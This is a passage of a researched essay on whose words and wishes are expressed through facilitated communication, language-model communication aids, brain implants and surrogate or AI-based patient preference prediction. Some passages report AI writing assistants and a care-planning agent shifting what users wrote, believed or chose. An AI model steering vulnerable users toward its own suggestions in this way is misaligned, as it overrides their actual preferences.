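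Measurements of movement have a similar limitation. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, a case report on one man, used motion sensors on his finger and the facilitator's. *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication* cites the finding that his finger began accelerating toward letters before the facilitator's did. So he was helping to move the hand, but a person can start a movement and still depend on someone else to choose where it ends.

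### Is the test fair?

Jaswal and colleagues give two reasons why someone might fail a message-passing test despite being able to communicate. An unfamiliar experiment can make an anxious person more anxious. The task may also be new to them, because letterboard lessons mostly use material the assistant already knows, whereas children who speak get years of practice telling adults things the adults don't know.

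Testers can reduce both anxiety and lack of practice. Wheeler and colleagues let people get used to the room, kept the sessions short and offered breaks. Montee and colleagues used familiar facilitators, stopped when someone seemed anxious, and concluded that anxiety did not explain the failures. Beals asks why anxiety should rule out a message-passing test but not a session in eye-tracking headgear. Lack of practice is a better objection, but people can practise before the test. Olney cites a 1996 study by Cardinal, Hanson and Wakeman in which some people passed words to a facilitator and improved with practice.

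Everyday communication also requires people to tell the helper things the helper may not know, such as "my tooth hurts" or "I hated the day centre." If a person can, for whatever reason, spell only what the helper already knows, the method can't reveal their preferences.

Some supporters consider the tests unethical. Elizabeth Bonker, a 28-year-old who spells on a keyboard that her mother holds, says that calls for testing show a lack of respect for disabled people. Many speaking people would resent having to prove that their words were their own, but they don't usually need a helper to communicate. Passing a test would also give a speller strong evidence against anyone who dismissed their messages.

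Consent to such a test is hard to establish, because the person's yes or no may come through the method being tested. Wheeler's team explained the study to the participants and asked for their agreement through facilitation. All 12 appeared to agree, but the team also got permission from a parent, guardian or consent committee, since nobody yet knew who was answering. A facilitated refusal would have been equally uncertain. Pushing the board away or trying to leave the room is a clearer refusal, and a tester should stop if the person does either.

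### Testing enough people

David Amaral, a psychiatry professor at the University of California, Davis, thinks both sides have become too dogmatic. He invited a commentary from supporters of further research. He believes that some autistic people may benefit, particularly those who go on to type independently. He calls message passing "a very reasonable strategy" for checking authorship, provided that researchers test enough people to see for whom a method works. He would like them to use other methods alongside message passing.

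Small studies could easily miss a minority of letterboard users who write their own messages. If that minority is 5%, a random group of 12 users has a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of including none of them. Researchers would need about 60 people for a 95% chance of including at least one.

The more people a study tests, the more will pass by luck. Suppose 200 people each answer ten questions with four options, and six correct answers count as a pass. Someone who guesses every answer has about a 2% chance of passing, so around four of the 200 would pass even if none could communicate this way. Researchers should therefore retest everyone who passes, using new questions. Asking people to spell the name of an object instead of choosing from four options would also make correct guesses much rarer.

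*Why we need to study assisted methods to teach typing* (Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues, 2026), a commentary that Amaral invited, calls for research but not for more message-passing studies or, at this stage, a randomised trial. Jaswal and his colleagues say they know people who now type independently and credit the assisted methods. Jaswal told KFF Health News, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that he had met a couple of hundred spellers and that only a handful could type independently.

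Beals, Hemsley and colleagues criticized the commentary in a letter, *Inaccurate Claims in a Recent Commentary Supporting Facilitated Communication* (2026), and the commentators replied with *Independent typers exist* (2026). In *ASHA 2025*, a critic disputes two well-known examples, saying that one person never used facilitated communication and that no video shows the other answering an unrehearsed question alone. If someone can answer new questions with nobody holding the board or prompting, those answers are clearly their own. But this doesn't prove that they wrote what they spelled with help years earlier, and only a comparison with other teaching could show that the assisted method enabled them to answer independently.

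### What a wrong attribution costs

In *State v. Stubblefield*, a New Jersey criminal case, a university professor claimed that a man with severe disabilities, known in the records as D.J., had consented through facilitated communication to sexual activity with her. A court had already found that he lacked legal capacity. jkancir's *The Plastic Letter Board* describes how D.J.'s mother and brother became suspicious and asked him questions that only he could answer. The facilitated answers were wrong. If the messages were not D.J.'s, he had never given the consent they expressed. A jury convicted the professor. In 2017 an appeal court overturned the conviction and ordered a new trial, and she later pleaded guilty to a lesser charge.

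Facilitated messages have also led to false accusations. *Controlled Studies* describes a father who had to leave home and have no contact with his son for six months because of abuse allegations typed with two facilitators. When researchers tested the son, whether he answered correctly depended on what the facilitator knew. The researchers concluded that he did not have the communication skills to make the allegations.

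Most mistakes would be less dramatic and harder to notice. A man might move house, or eat a breakfast he dislikes every morning, because his facilitator thought he had asked for it. An AI system that learned from his messages would get better at predicting the facilitator. A false message can also distract people from a way of communicating that works. In 1996, Simon, Whitehair and Toll tested someone who conveyed no messages through facilitated communication but was 100% accurate when exchanging pictures. The person also preferred the pictures.

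The opposite mistake also does harm. If everyone ignores a woman who really is spelling her own words, she loses what may be her only way to discuss her health, her past or where she wants to live. Amaral's proposal matters because a blanket rule of believing or dismissing every speller would not protect both her and D.J.

### The dispute over public support

In January 2026, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., appointed several supporters of these methods to the Interagency Autism Coordinating Committee, a federal panel, including Bonker and another nonspeaking member. At the first public session with the new members, on 28 April, three other members said their nonspeaking adult children were learning to communicate by spelling. The committee passed a resolution, with wording from Bonker, that called "robust" communication programmes essential. Bonker wants the government to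 pay for training in assisted spelling and thinks every nonspeaking person over five should be able to try it.

ASHA, the speech and hearing association, has discouraged both facilitated communication and rapid prompting since 2018. In March 2026, autism researchers and advocates set up a rival Independent Autism Coordinating Committee. One member, Amy Lutz, whose adult son is severely autistic, opposed spending any public money on spelling methods when disability services are short of funds. She also argued that people trained in these methods miss out on education backed by better evidence.

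A similar dispute arose in New York that month, when state senator Patricia Fahy amended a disability rights bill to limit payments to "verified" methods that protect the person's autonomy. Some supporters of spelling attacked the change. Families are also asking school boards and courts for spelling lessons.

"Verified" could mean approving a method for everyone or checking each person who uses it. Approving a method for everyone would be a mistake if it worked for only a few people, and checking individuals would require an agreed procedure. In 2023, after a dispute over typed contributions to a federal research meeting, Stephen Camarata, a speech scientist at Vanderbilt University, proposed a standard protocol for validating authorship, which organisers would disclose as they do conflicts of interest. Connie Kasari, one of the meeting's organisers, had taken a simpler approach and held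 long online conversations with the invited typers without a facilitator present.

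## When a language model completes the message, whose preference does it express?

A message can contain words the person didn't choose even when nobody touches their hand or holds a board. Suppose a woman types "brother" and "no" into her communication aid, meaning that she doesn't want to live with her brother. A language model builds a sentence around the two words, and the aid says aloud, "No, I haven't seen my brother lately."

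### From the next word to the whole reply

Communication aids use language models in several ways. In this table, the user's share of the message shrinks from top to bottom.

| What the aid does | What the user supplies | What the language model supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the next word | The words so far, and the choice of each new one | A short list of likely words |
| Expands abbreviations | The first letter of each word | The remaining letters |
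| Writes a sentence from keywords | A few important words | The grammar, the word order and sometimes the attitude |
| Suggests a whole reply | At most, a press to accept it | Every word, based on what the partner said or on a stored profile |

Pease and Griffiths report in *Expressing Authentic Voice within Co-Creative AI Partnerships* that even simple word prediction once drew complaints that it was "putting words in people's mouths". Abbreviations leave more room for error. The letters "iwtsh" fit both "I want to stay here" and "I want to see him", and the model will list the more common one first. With keywords, the model has to guess how the words relate, as it did with "brother" and "no".

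A language model can save the user a lot of effort. *Your voice is your voice* (Xu, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes KWickChat, which writes sentences from keywords and cut keystrokes by about 71%. SpeakFaster, which expands abbreviations for people with ALS who type by eye gaze, saved 57% more movements than an ordinary predictive keyboard. At the scanning speed of 8.6 characters a minute worked out earlier, a 50-character sentence takes nearly six minutes to spell in full, but less than two with 71% fewer selections.

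These figures leave out the time people spend reading suggestions. The SpeakFaster result also comes from a simulation, so no user had to decide whether a sentence was close enough to what they meant. Counting keystrokes does not distinguish a sentence the user wanted from one the user settled for.

### A model trained on one man's conversations

Tobias Weinberg, a researcher at Cornell Tech in New York, lost his speech as a teenager and has used AAC full time for more than a decade. He usually types on his phone and shows people the screen. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when he trained a language model on his own conversations and used it every day. The study, presented at the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, is autoethnographic, meaning that Weinberg studied his own experience.

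For seven months, an app stored the 19,764 messages Weinberg typed in face-to-face conversation, which averaged 8.5 words. The team removed messages he didn't want to disclose, and a filter for offensive language removed another 269. They cut each remaining message at every word to make training examples, so that the model learned to continue "hello, how" with "are you?" Weinberg had several models complete phrases such as "my research is" and chose the one that sounded most like him, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini that cost about $120 to train.

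He then used the model for three months. Each time he finished a word, it suggested a continuation in grey text. He could accept all of it or only the first few words. If he kept typing, the suggestion disappeared.

He accepted suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages, taking 7.5 words on average. If his messages were about as long as before, the model wrote roughly 2% of his words. He averaged 41.7 words a minute with suggestions and 31.4 without, but his speed varied greatly from message to message. He used too few suggestions for them to have made his conversation a third faster overall, and the paper calls the improvement marginal.

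The model affected what he said before it had suggested any words. He knew the app was storing his messages, so he swore less and avoided gossip and dark jokes. Once, he went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour because he didn't want a record of it. The filtering then removed more of this kind of language, partly on purpose, because he didn't trust a model to decide when to swear on his behalf. As a result, the model learned a more polite version of him.

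Over the three months of use, he rated his control over his "voice" at an average of 3.94 out of 5. The suggestions worked best when he was explaining his research. In one meeting, he accepted nine in full, totaling 74 words. They were nearly useless when he was helping a friend fix some code, and he rejected 738 of them. He also rejected all 130 suggestions he got at an airport when he was late for a flight.

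A model can add content as well as speed. When he was describing another study, the model added that its author had "later analyzed the themes in the responses". He accepted the suggestion, which was accurate, but he hadn't been planning to say it. That does little harm in a description of someone's research methods. But if a woman is answering a question about where she wants to live, and the model adds "but I don't really mind", accepting the addition could change where she lives.

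The model also captured parts of his identity that generic software misses. It switched between English and Spanish as he does. It suggested *doradito*, an Argentine word for nicely browned that wasn't in the training data but that he would have used himself. But it also brought up his religious background when he was introducing himself to academics, and it completed a story about his family with details he had mentioned only once or twice. People reading his screen sometimes mistook a grey suggestion for something he had said, and a friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

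Weinberg could reject a suggestion without extra effort by typing the next letter, so his acceptances are fairly good evidence of what he meant. Someone who needs five minutes to spell a sentence has a strong reason to accept one that is nearly right, so their acceptances are weaker evidence of what they wanted. Weinberg also reads fluently, types on a full keyboard and helped to design the app. The study can't show how such a model would affect someone with a cognitive disability.

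### Two million words from a speech implant

A speech implant turns brain activity into text, and a language model helps produce nearly every word. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS who was 45 when he joined the trial. He is paralysed, and strangers can't understand his speech. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech movements. Over nearly two years, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, including time when it was on but idle. He produced 183,060 sentences (1,960,163 words) at an average of 56 words a minute, compared with the 6.3 he had managed with a head-controlled mouse.

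When he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which of 39 English speech sounds he is attempting. A language model combines these estimates with the likelihood of words following one another to find the most likely sequences from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The words appear on a screen as he goes. When he finishes, a larger language model helps choose between the leading candidates. He can then correct the words, rate their accuracy and have the computer read them aloud in a voice modelled on his own.

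Suppose he tries to say "I can wait", and his brain signals fit that phrase twice as well as "I can't wait". If the language model treats "I can't wait" as five times as common, the computer will display "I can't wait". As with the woman's tea, a strong prior can outweigh a correct signal, and here it would reverse his meaning.

Other research suggests how much these systems rely on their language models. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) cites a 2021 implant study in which the language model cut the typical word error rate by 35 percentage points. In *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, Khanday (2026) decoded signals from a person with ALS without an outside language model and got 23.8% of characters wrong. If the mistakes were independent, only about a quarter of five-letter words would be fully correct. In *Brain2Speech-Net* (2026), systems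 with a 125,000-word language model got 21–23% of words wrong, compared with 47% for one that turned brain signals directly into sound without such a model. The designs differed in other ways, so the language model may not account for the whole gap.

There is good evidence that the man's messages are still his own. In regular checks, the researchers showed him sentences to say on a screen and compared the decoded words with them. This works much like a message-passing test, with the decoder in the position of a facilitator who can't see the picture. The latest version of the decoder got 99.2% of the words right, whereas nobody passed the New York test of facilitated communication.

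Accuracy was lower at home, where nobody could independently check what he had meant to say. He rated 53.3% of sentences as completely correct, corrected another 12.9% and rated 26.1% as mostly correct, which leaves about 14,000 sentences that were wrong. In the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026), he explains that "mostly correct" means at least two-thirds of the words are right. A sentence could therefore earn this rating even if a missing "not" reversed its meaning. Some mistakes also read smoothly. One sentence rated "mostly correct" says that somebody was creating a video game for killer whales, and a visitor might not have known which part was wrong.

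For an earlier paper, *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024) checked some of his conversations more closely. They confirmed what he had meant in 925 of 1,189 sentences by asking him, looking at the context and examining the decoded sounds. Only 3.7% of the words in those sentences were wrong. The error rate may have been higher in the sentences they could not confirm, but in one session they checked all 43 sentences with him, and 2.5% of the words were wrong.

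Later changes gave the language model more influence. About a year after the surgery, the team began giving it the man's recent sentences so it could choose a continuation that fit the topic. This probably helps most of the time, but it also makes an abrupt change of subject harder to decode, and a mistake in one sentence can affect the next. The man says that sentences of three words or fewer are decoded worst because they give the decoder so little context. These include important requests and refusals, such as "stop that" and "not today."

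The correction menu also relies on predictions. It offers replacement words that fit the context, so an unusual word may be missing. He can instead spell the word aloud or use an on-screen keyboard, but both are slower. He estimates that when he tries to correct a sentence, he gets it completely right 30–40% of the time.

*Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review, distinguishes controlling whether a message is sent from controlling how it is worded. The man can do both, and he does the first by deciding whether the computer reads a sentence aloud. The review notes that a confirmation step takes time and can interrupt a conversation. He sometimes turns off the rating step when he needs to talk quickly in an emergency, but says this affects less than 1% of his sentences.

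### Is this facilitated communication again?

Griffiths and colleagues base their comparison with facilitated communication on casuistry, the method of judging a new case by an older one that people have already decided.

The researchers used ChatGPT to try two uses of language models that they consider similar. In the first, it replied to a conversation partner without any input from a user. When the partner mentioned the rain and a pub crawl on Friday, ChatGPT sympathised about the weather and said the pub crawl sounded like a great time. The exchange was friendly and believable, but ChatGPT's replies didn't express anyone's opinion of rain or pubs. In the second, the researchers gave ChatGPT a short profile of a woman from Mansfield who likes Marvel comics, McDonald's and Manchester City. Each time they typed "next", it produced a chatty remark in her name, such as praise for the team's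 recent form. If a carer had written the profile, ChatGPT could be praising a team the woman had never watched.

As in facilitated communication, listeners hear a fluent message and attribute it to the disabled person, although someone or something else supplied the content. The carer who wrote the profile may be as sincere as a facilitator and just as unaware of how much they contributed. A false message can also sound more convincing if the model has learned the person's style. Weinberg chose his model because it sounded like him, which makes it pleasant to use but also makes his friends less likely to notice a sentence he didn't mean.

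The comparison is much weaker when the user can read a suggestion and reject it. A facilitator influences the same movement that the person would need to make to object. A suggestion on a screen appears before the user acts, and the user can refuse it with a movement that the model doesn't control. Someone who approves a sentence this way is much like a manager who signs a letter drafted by an assistant. The manager is responsible for the letter, provided they read it and could have sent it back.

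Griffiths and colleagues accept this distinction between a user who understands and chooses a message and one who doesn't understand what the aid is producing, and they don't claim that every aid with a language model would become "techno-FC". The difficult cases fall between these two. A man may understand a suggestion when he hears it but be unable to write a better one. If the aid offers him three replies to an invitation and all three accept it, his choice shows only which acceptance he prefers, and he may not want to go. Adding "none of these" as an option would help, as it does when a partner reads a list of choices aloud.

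Researchers can also rerun a model, unlike a facilitator. They can give it the same conversation with the user's input removed, as many times as they like, without making anyone feel accused. A facilitator can't forget what they have seen and may refuse to take part.

Children who are still learning language face a further risk. Griffiths and colleagues worry that if a model turns one or two symbols into an adult sentence, these children could lose the chance to work out what they think. If a child selects "nervous" and the aid says, "I was nervous about starting at my new school, but I'm excited too," she may accept the sentence because it sounds right. If a therapist had asked what she was nervous about, the therapist would have learned more, and the child might have too.

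### Speed, authorship and being doubted

Some AAC users knowingly give up part of the authorship of a message. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (Weinberg, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which users accepted less control over the wording so that they could make a humorous comment in time. Other people in that study disliked the way AI replies blurred the line between their own voice and the system's. Both preferences are reasonable, and the same person might have one at a party and the other at a meeting about their care. Designers therefore override some users' preferences whether they ban whole suggested replies to protect authenticity or turn them on by default.

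AAC users also face suspicion from other people. *I, Robot?* cites research in which users worried that using AI replies would make them look lazy or inauthentic. Speaking people use autocomplete, stock phrases and greeting cards without anyone asking whether the sentiment is theirs. Weinberg felt that his friend's doubt about who was talking undermined his presence in the conversation, although the model wrote only about one word in 50.

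In *Techno-ethics, AI and AAC*, Moulam (2026), who uses AAC herself, worries that predicted replies may give more vulnerable users answers they would not have chosen. She says a simple on/off button is weak protection because a user could press it by accident or misunderstand it. She wants an audit trail that explains changes to an AI system's data, and she reads the EU's AI Act as requiring AI-generated content to be identifiable.

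However, if the aid labeled a message "written with AI" whenever the user accepted a single predicted word, listeners might discount everything the user said. A private record of which words the user typed and which the model supplied would be less intrusive. The user could show it to someone when a message mattered, such as an answer about surgery, and otherwise keep it to themselves.

Approval is limited evidence of a person's preference, because suggestions can change what people think. *I, Robot?* cites experiments in which writing assistants with a built-in opinion influenced what people wrote and what they believed afterwards. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* cites another study, in which AI help shifted the meaning of people's text toward more conventional views. If an aid keeps suggesting that a woman enjoys her day centre, she may come to agree, and asking her to confirm the message would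 not reveal the influence. Letting her answer before she sees any suggestion would reduce the problem.

### Checks a developer could run

A developer can estimate how much a user needed to contribute to a message by checking how often the model writes it without her input. Suppose a woman's friend says, "We're going to the pub on Friday." Without the woman's input, the model writes "Sounds great!" half the time and "I'd rather stay at home" once in 1,000 attempts. If her communication aid then produces "Sounds great!", she needed to contribute only 1 bit of information (log₂ 2). For "I'd rather stay at home", she needed to contribute about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). A low figure doesn't show that the message is false, since she may love the pub. But if nearly all the messages her aid produces have low figures, listeners are learning very little about her.

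Researchers have tried versions of this check on systems that decode brain signals. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024) tested programs meant to turn EEG recordings into the sentence a person was reading, and found that they scored about the same on random noise as on real recordings. The programs had looked successful because they were tested with teacher forcing, which supplies the correct previous words each time a program predicts the next one. This at least tripled the scores. Without it, the programs' output often began with "He was", whatever the person had read. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) notes that several leading systems still depend on teacher forcing.

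A person's brain signals can also add to what a language model predicts. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) compared a language model alone, a brain decoder alone and the two together. The combination worked better than either alone, and the improvement depended on matching each word with its own brain response. The brain signals helped most with verbs, while the language model contributed most to function words, which mainly serve a grammatical role. Words such as "not" and "can't" are often counted among these, so a developer should measure separately how often a system gets them right.

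A developer could next check whether reversing the user's signal changes the message. The test could take 50 questions, such as "Do you want to go swimming?", and run each twice with the same context, once with the user's input as "yes" and once as "no". If the meaning reverses in 48 of the 50 pairs, the user controls the answer. If it reverses in only 20, the aid gives the same answer to the other 30 questions whatever the user wants. The comparison with mismatched brain responses is similar, but researchers don't seem to have published a reversal test on the aids that people operate by typing or choosing symbols. Such a test would need no new equipment and no effort from users.

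Tests should also include messages to which the model assigns a low probability. Suppose 95% of a man's messages are ordinary and his aid gets 99% of them right, while the other 5% are surprising and it gets 40% of those right. The aid's overall accuracy is 96%, even though it gets most of his surprising messages wrong. Those may be the messages that matter most, such as "I don't want to see my brother any more." The evidence so far is indirect. Typing with Nomon slowed down when a phrase contained a word missing from the language model, and in the 2024 implant paper, the decoder recognised a word more accurately the more often it had appeared in the training data. A direct test would ask users to copy sentences that are grammatical but surprising, and report accuracy on these separately.

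All three checks examine the software, but a user's approval is informative only if the user can also refuse. With the user's agreement, a developer could occasionally include a plainly false suggestion, such as the wrong home town, which the aid would never speak aloud. Weinberg's hundreds of rejections and the implant user's "incorrect" ratings already show that both users can reject a bad sentence. If someone accepts the wrong town as readily as the right one, their acceptance of "I'm happy at the day centre" is not evidence that they are happy there.

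## When may another person's judgement or a prediction stand in for the person's own answer?

Some people accept every sentence a device offers, and others give no signal that anyone can interpret. Somebody still has to decide where they live and which treatments they have. A person who answers or decides for someone else is called a proxy or, in medical writing, a surrogate. Capacity is the ability to understand a particular decision and weigh it up. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lacked capacity when a key decision was due. Many of these patients could decide for themselves a week earlier, whereas someone with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities (PIMD) may never have been able to.

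### Three standards

Suppose a woman with advanced dementia keeps falling at home, and her son must decide whether to move her into a care home. She used to say she would never live in one, but she sings when she goes there for lunch and cries when she is alone in her kitchen. His decision may depend on which standard he applies.

| Standard | What the son has to work out | Where it points |
|---|---|---|
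| Best interests | What would be best for her overall, including her health, safety and happiness | Probably the care home |
| Substituted judgement | What she would choose now if she still had capacity, given her earlier statements and values | Probably her own home |
| Best interpretation of will and preferences | What everything she has expressed, then and now, most likely means she wants | Unclear, because her old statements and her present reactions disagree |

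Funer and Hempeler describe the order that medical ethics usually follows. A proxy first looks for wishes the patient stated in advance, ideally in an advance directive, a document written while the patient had capacity. If none fit, the proxy uses substituted judgement. The proxy uses best interests last, for patients who have never had capacity or whose values nobody knows. A United Nations committee introduced the third standard and wants it to replace best interests altogether.

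### Does the UN convention forbid deciding for others?

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, gives disabled people legal capacity "on an equal basis with others". Legal capacity covers having rights and using them, for example by signing a lease or refusing an operation. Governments must provide the support people need to use their rights and ensure that any measures respect the person's "rights, will and preferences". The article does not specify whether one person may decide for another.

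In its General Comment No. 1 (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities told governments to replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making. It also said that if nobody can establish what a person wants after significant efforts, decisions must be based on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences rather than on their best interests.

*Article 12 CRPD* (2018), a legal commentary, traces the article's silence on substitution to the negotiations. Canada proposed letting an independent authority appoint a representative for someone who could not exercise legal capacity even with support. Many governments liked the proposal, but a coalition of disability organisations opposed it. The chair asked the coalition whether there weren't some extreme cases, and the coalition replied that support could range from zero to 100%. When the chair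 asked whether 100% support wasn't just substitution, the coalition said that 100% would become 99%, then 98%, and so on. One participant later compared the final wording to a periscope through which each side could see what it wanted.

Critics read the same history differently. The commentary cites Martin and others, who found that no government's representative had explicitly called for abolishing substitute decisions. When they ratified the convention, Canada, Australia, Norway and five other countries declared that they understood it to allow such decisions or guardianship. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015 that the committee's reading could undermine other rights, including those to health and life. By 2018, no country had abolished substitute decisions entirely.

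The committee's supporters have a strong case against guardianship as many countries practise it, which can take away someone's right to vote, marry or own property. Their case is weaker for a person who gives no interpretable answer. The woman's son will decide whether she moves, whatever the law calls it, and describing his decision as 100% support could make it look like hers. The standards do differ when her preference is clear: if she plainly wants to stay at home but understands little of the danger, her son can overrule her under the best-interests standard but not under the committee's. People with dementia are perhaps the largest group this affects in industrialised countries, yet according to the commentary, they seem to have had little part in the negotiations.

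### How well do relatives predict?

Substituted judgement works only if the proxy knows what the person would have chosen. Researchers test this by asking patients who still have capacity which treatments they would want in imagined situations, then asking their relatives to predict the answers. David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 such studies in 2006 and found that relatives were right 68% of the time, and that relatives whom the patients had picked for the role did no better.

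Other studies report similar or lower accuracy. Howard and colleagues, in *AJOB Empirical Bioethics*, cite a range of 54% to 68%, where random guessing would get 50%. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, mention a study in which relatives predicted whether patients would want to take part in research and were right only a little more than half the time.

Even 68% may overstate what relatives know about the individual. If 70% of patients would refuse a treatment, always predicting refusal would score 70%.

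One likely reason for the errors is that proxies draw on their own values. In a survey reported in Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026), nearly 6,000 people advised the family of an imaginary 85-year-old who was unconscious after a sudden illness. People who would want life-sustaining treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it. Overall, 39.8% recommended it for a patient with normal cognition and 21.5% for one with dementia. Even when the patient had asked for treatment in an advance directive, respondents were 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend it if the patient had dementia. The descriptions didn't say how severe the dementia was or how likely the patient was to survive, so respondents had to assume these. Real families would know more about the patient but would also be under more strain.

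Carers also misjudge everyday likes, as the choice tests showed, but the person can correct those mistakes, for example by pushing away juice they don't want. A relative who refuses a ventilator on someone's behalf may never find out that the person would have wanted it.

### Predicting from other people's answers, or from the person's own records

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative, the patient preference predictor, which they set out in detail in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about their age, sex, religion, education, health, attitudes and experiences, and ask what treatment they would want in various situations. A model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate how likely an incapacitated patient was to want a treatment. For a 65-year-old woman with late-stage cancer and a chest infection, it might estimate that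 70% of similar people would decline intensive care.

Funer and Hempeler list three roles that Rid and Wendler considered for the estimate. It could simply inform the discussion between doctors and family. It could be a weak default, which applies unless the family objects, or a strong default, which applies unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed using a language model instead. Developers would train it further on one person's emails, blog posts, medical records and answers to questions about values. If that person lost the capacity to make decisions, doctors and relatives could describe the situation to the model and ask what the person would want. The model would answer in words and could offer reasons.

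The best test so far used a simpler kind of model. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One version of the model used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in a medical record, and the third added more about the person's own preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners. The highest accuracy was 70.6%, averaged over five rounds of testing on people left out of the training data. That is about the same as the best figures for relatives, though the test covered only a single yes/no question.

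Earp and colleagues cite a higher figure from a study in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind gave a language model a two-hour interview with each of 1,052 people and had it answer a general social survey as that person would. The model scored about 85%, but this is how often it matched people's answers relative to how often they repeated those answers themselves two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the model matched 68%. The survey also wasn't about medical treatment.

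*P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from the National University of Singapore's medical school, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype but doesn't give the number of participants. If participants saw the prototype's answers before giving their own, some of that agreement could be the result of persuasion. According to *Patient preference predictors revisited*, no clinic had adopted a patient preference predictor 18 years after the first one was proposed.

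A predictor about as accurate as a relative could still be useful as a second opinion. Suppose a daughter predicts her father's yes/no choices correctly 68% of the time, a program is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Their predictions will match in about 57% of cases, and those matching predictions will be right 83% of the time (0.68 × 0.70 ÷ 0.572). When the predictions differ, the program will be right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. On these figures, a family can be more confident when the program's prediction matches theirs, but a different prediction is not a good reason to overrule them. The gain would be smaller in practice, because the daughter and the program may both be wrong when her father's wishes are unusual.

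### Objections to the predictors, and the replies

The oldest objection to predicting a person's answer from group averages is that they may not fit the individual. A woman's age and religion may correlate with refusing intensive care, but she might not want either to decide the matter. Using averages can also let other people's circumstances affect her treatment. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A model trained on those orders could treat distrust of hospitals as a lasting wish for resuscitation.

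Earp and colleagues designed the personalised version to answer this objection, but its predictions may still drift towards the average view. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later helped to build the Swiss predictor, warned that a language model might reproduce the views most common in its original training data, even when the patient held opposite views. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* cites earlier findings that simulated respondents vary less than real people. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues reply that developers can adjust how much weight the personal data carry, and that only testing will show how well this works. Such tests should report accuracy separately for people with minority views.

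*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that personalised predictors face a dilemma. For example, if a man's emails state what he wanted, his family can read them. If they don't, the model has to guess from unrelated messages, such as those about football. This is a good argument against trusting a fluent answer, but it overlooks the work of searching. Few families could read thirty years of emails in an afternoon, so a program that found the relevant ones would be useful even if it predicted nothing.

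Other critics object that even a correct prediction would be right for the wrong reasons. They think respecting someone's autonomy means deciding on grounds that person would endorse. Earp and colleagues answer that if a grandfather doesn't want treatment in a coma, it helps to know this even if nobody knows why. They add that a language model can give reasons, and imagine one citing a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live unable to communicate. The family can check whether that email exists and what prompted it, but they can't tell from the explanation whether the email produced the prediction, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any answer.

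The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can notice a mistake. If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, the patient can't say the prediction was wrong. If the patient recovers, the illness may have changed what they want, so their approval is imperfect evidence too. Earp and colleagues accept this and point out that it applies equally to relatives' judgements. They suggest comparing methods on people who still have capacity and on people who are about to lose it. Those comparisons can show which method makes fewer mistakes overall. But at 70.6% accuracy, a predictor would be wrong for 294 of every 1,000 patients, and no family could tell from its own case whether the prediction was wrong.

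Relatives may also find a numerical prediction hard to argue with. Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, worry that exhausted relatives would feel they had to go along with it. Earp and colleagues would make the tool optional and leave the decision with people, but this protects only relatives who are confident enough to disagree with the tool in front of a doctor.

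The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that an advance directive is an act as well as evidence, because someone who signs one has made a decision and authorised other people to carry it out. Funer and Hempeler draw on this argument to point out that a prediction, however accurate, is only evidence about what the person might have decided. They would therefore put more effort into helping people write directives, and keep prediction for cases where there isn't one.

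A prediction can be combined with the person's own answer if it is made while they still have capacity. A program could draft a directive for the person to correct and sign. But reading the draft may change their mind. Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* describes a trial of AI agents for planning future care. In about 12% of cases, participants adopted the agent's view after it had opposed their first choice. Some may have reconsidered, and others may have given in to a fluent argument. Keeping the first answer alongside the final one would at least let a relative see that it had changed.

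### When past and present wishes conflict

People with dementia often leave a long record that could be used to predict their preferences, but it describes them before they had dementia. Philosophers usually discuss this problem using the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the medical student Andrew Firlik described in 1991. She read novels by opening them at random pages, painted the same picture again and again, and seemed remarkably happy.

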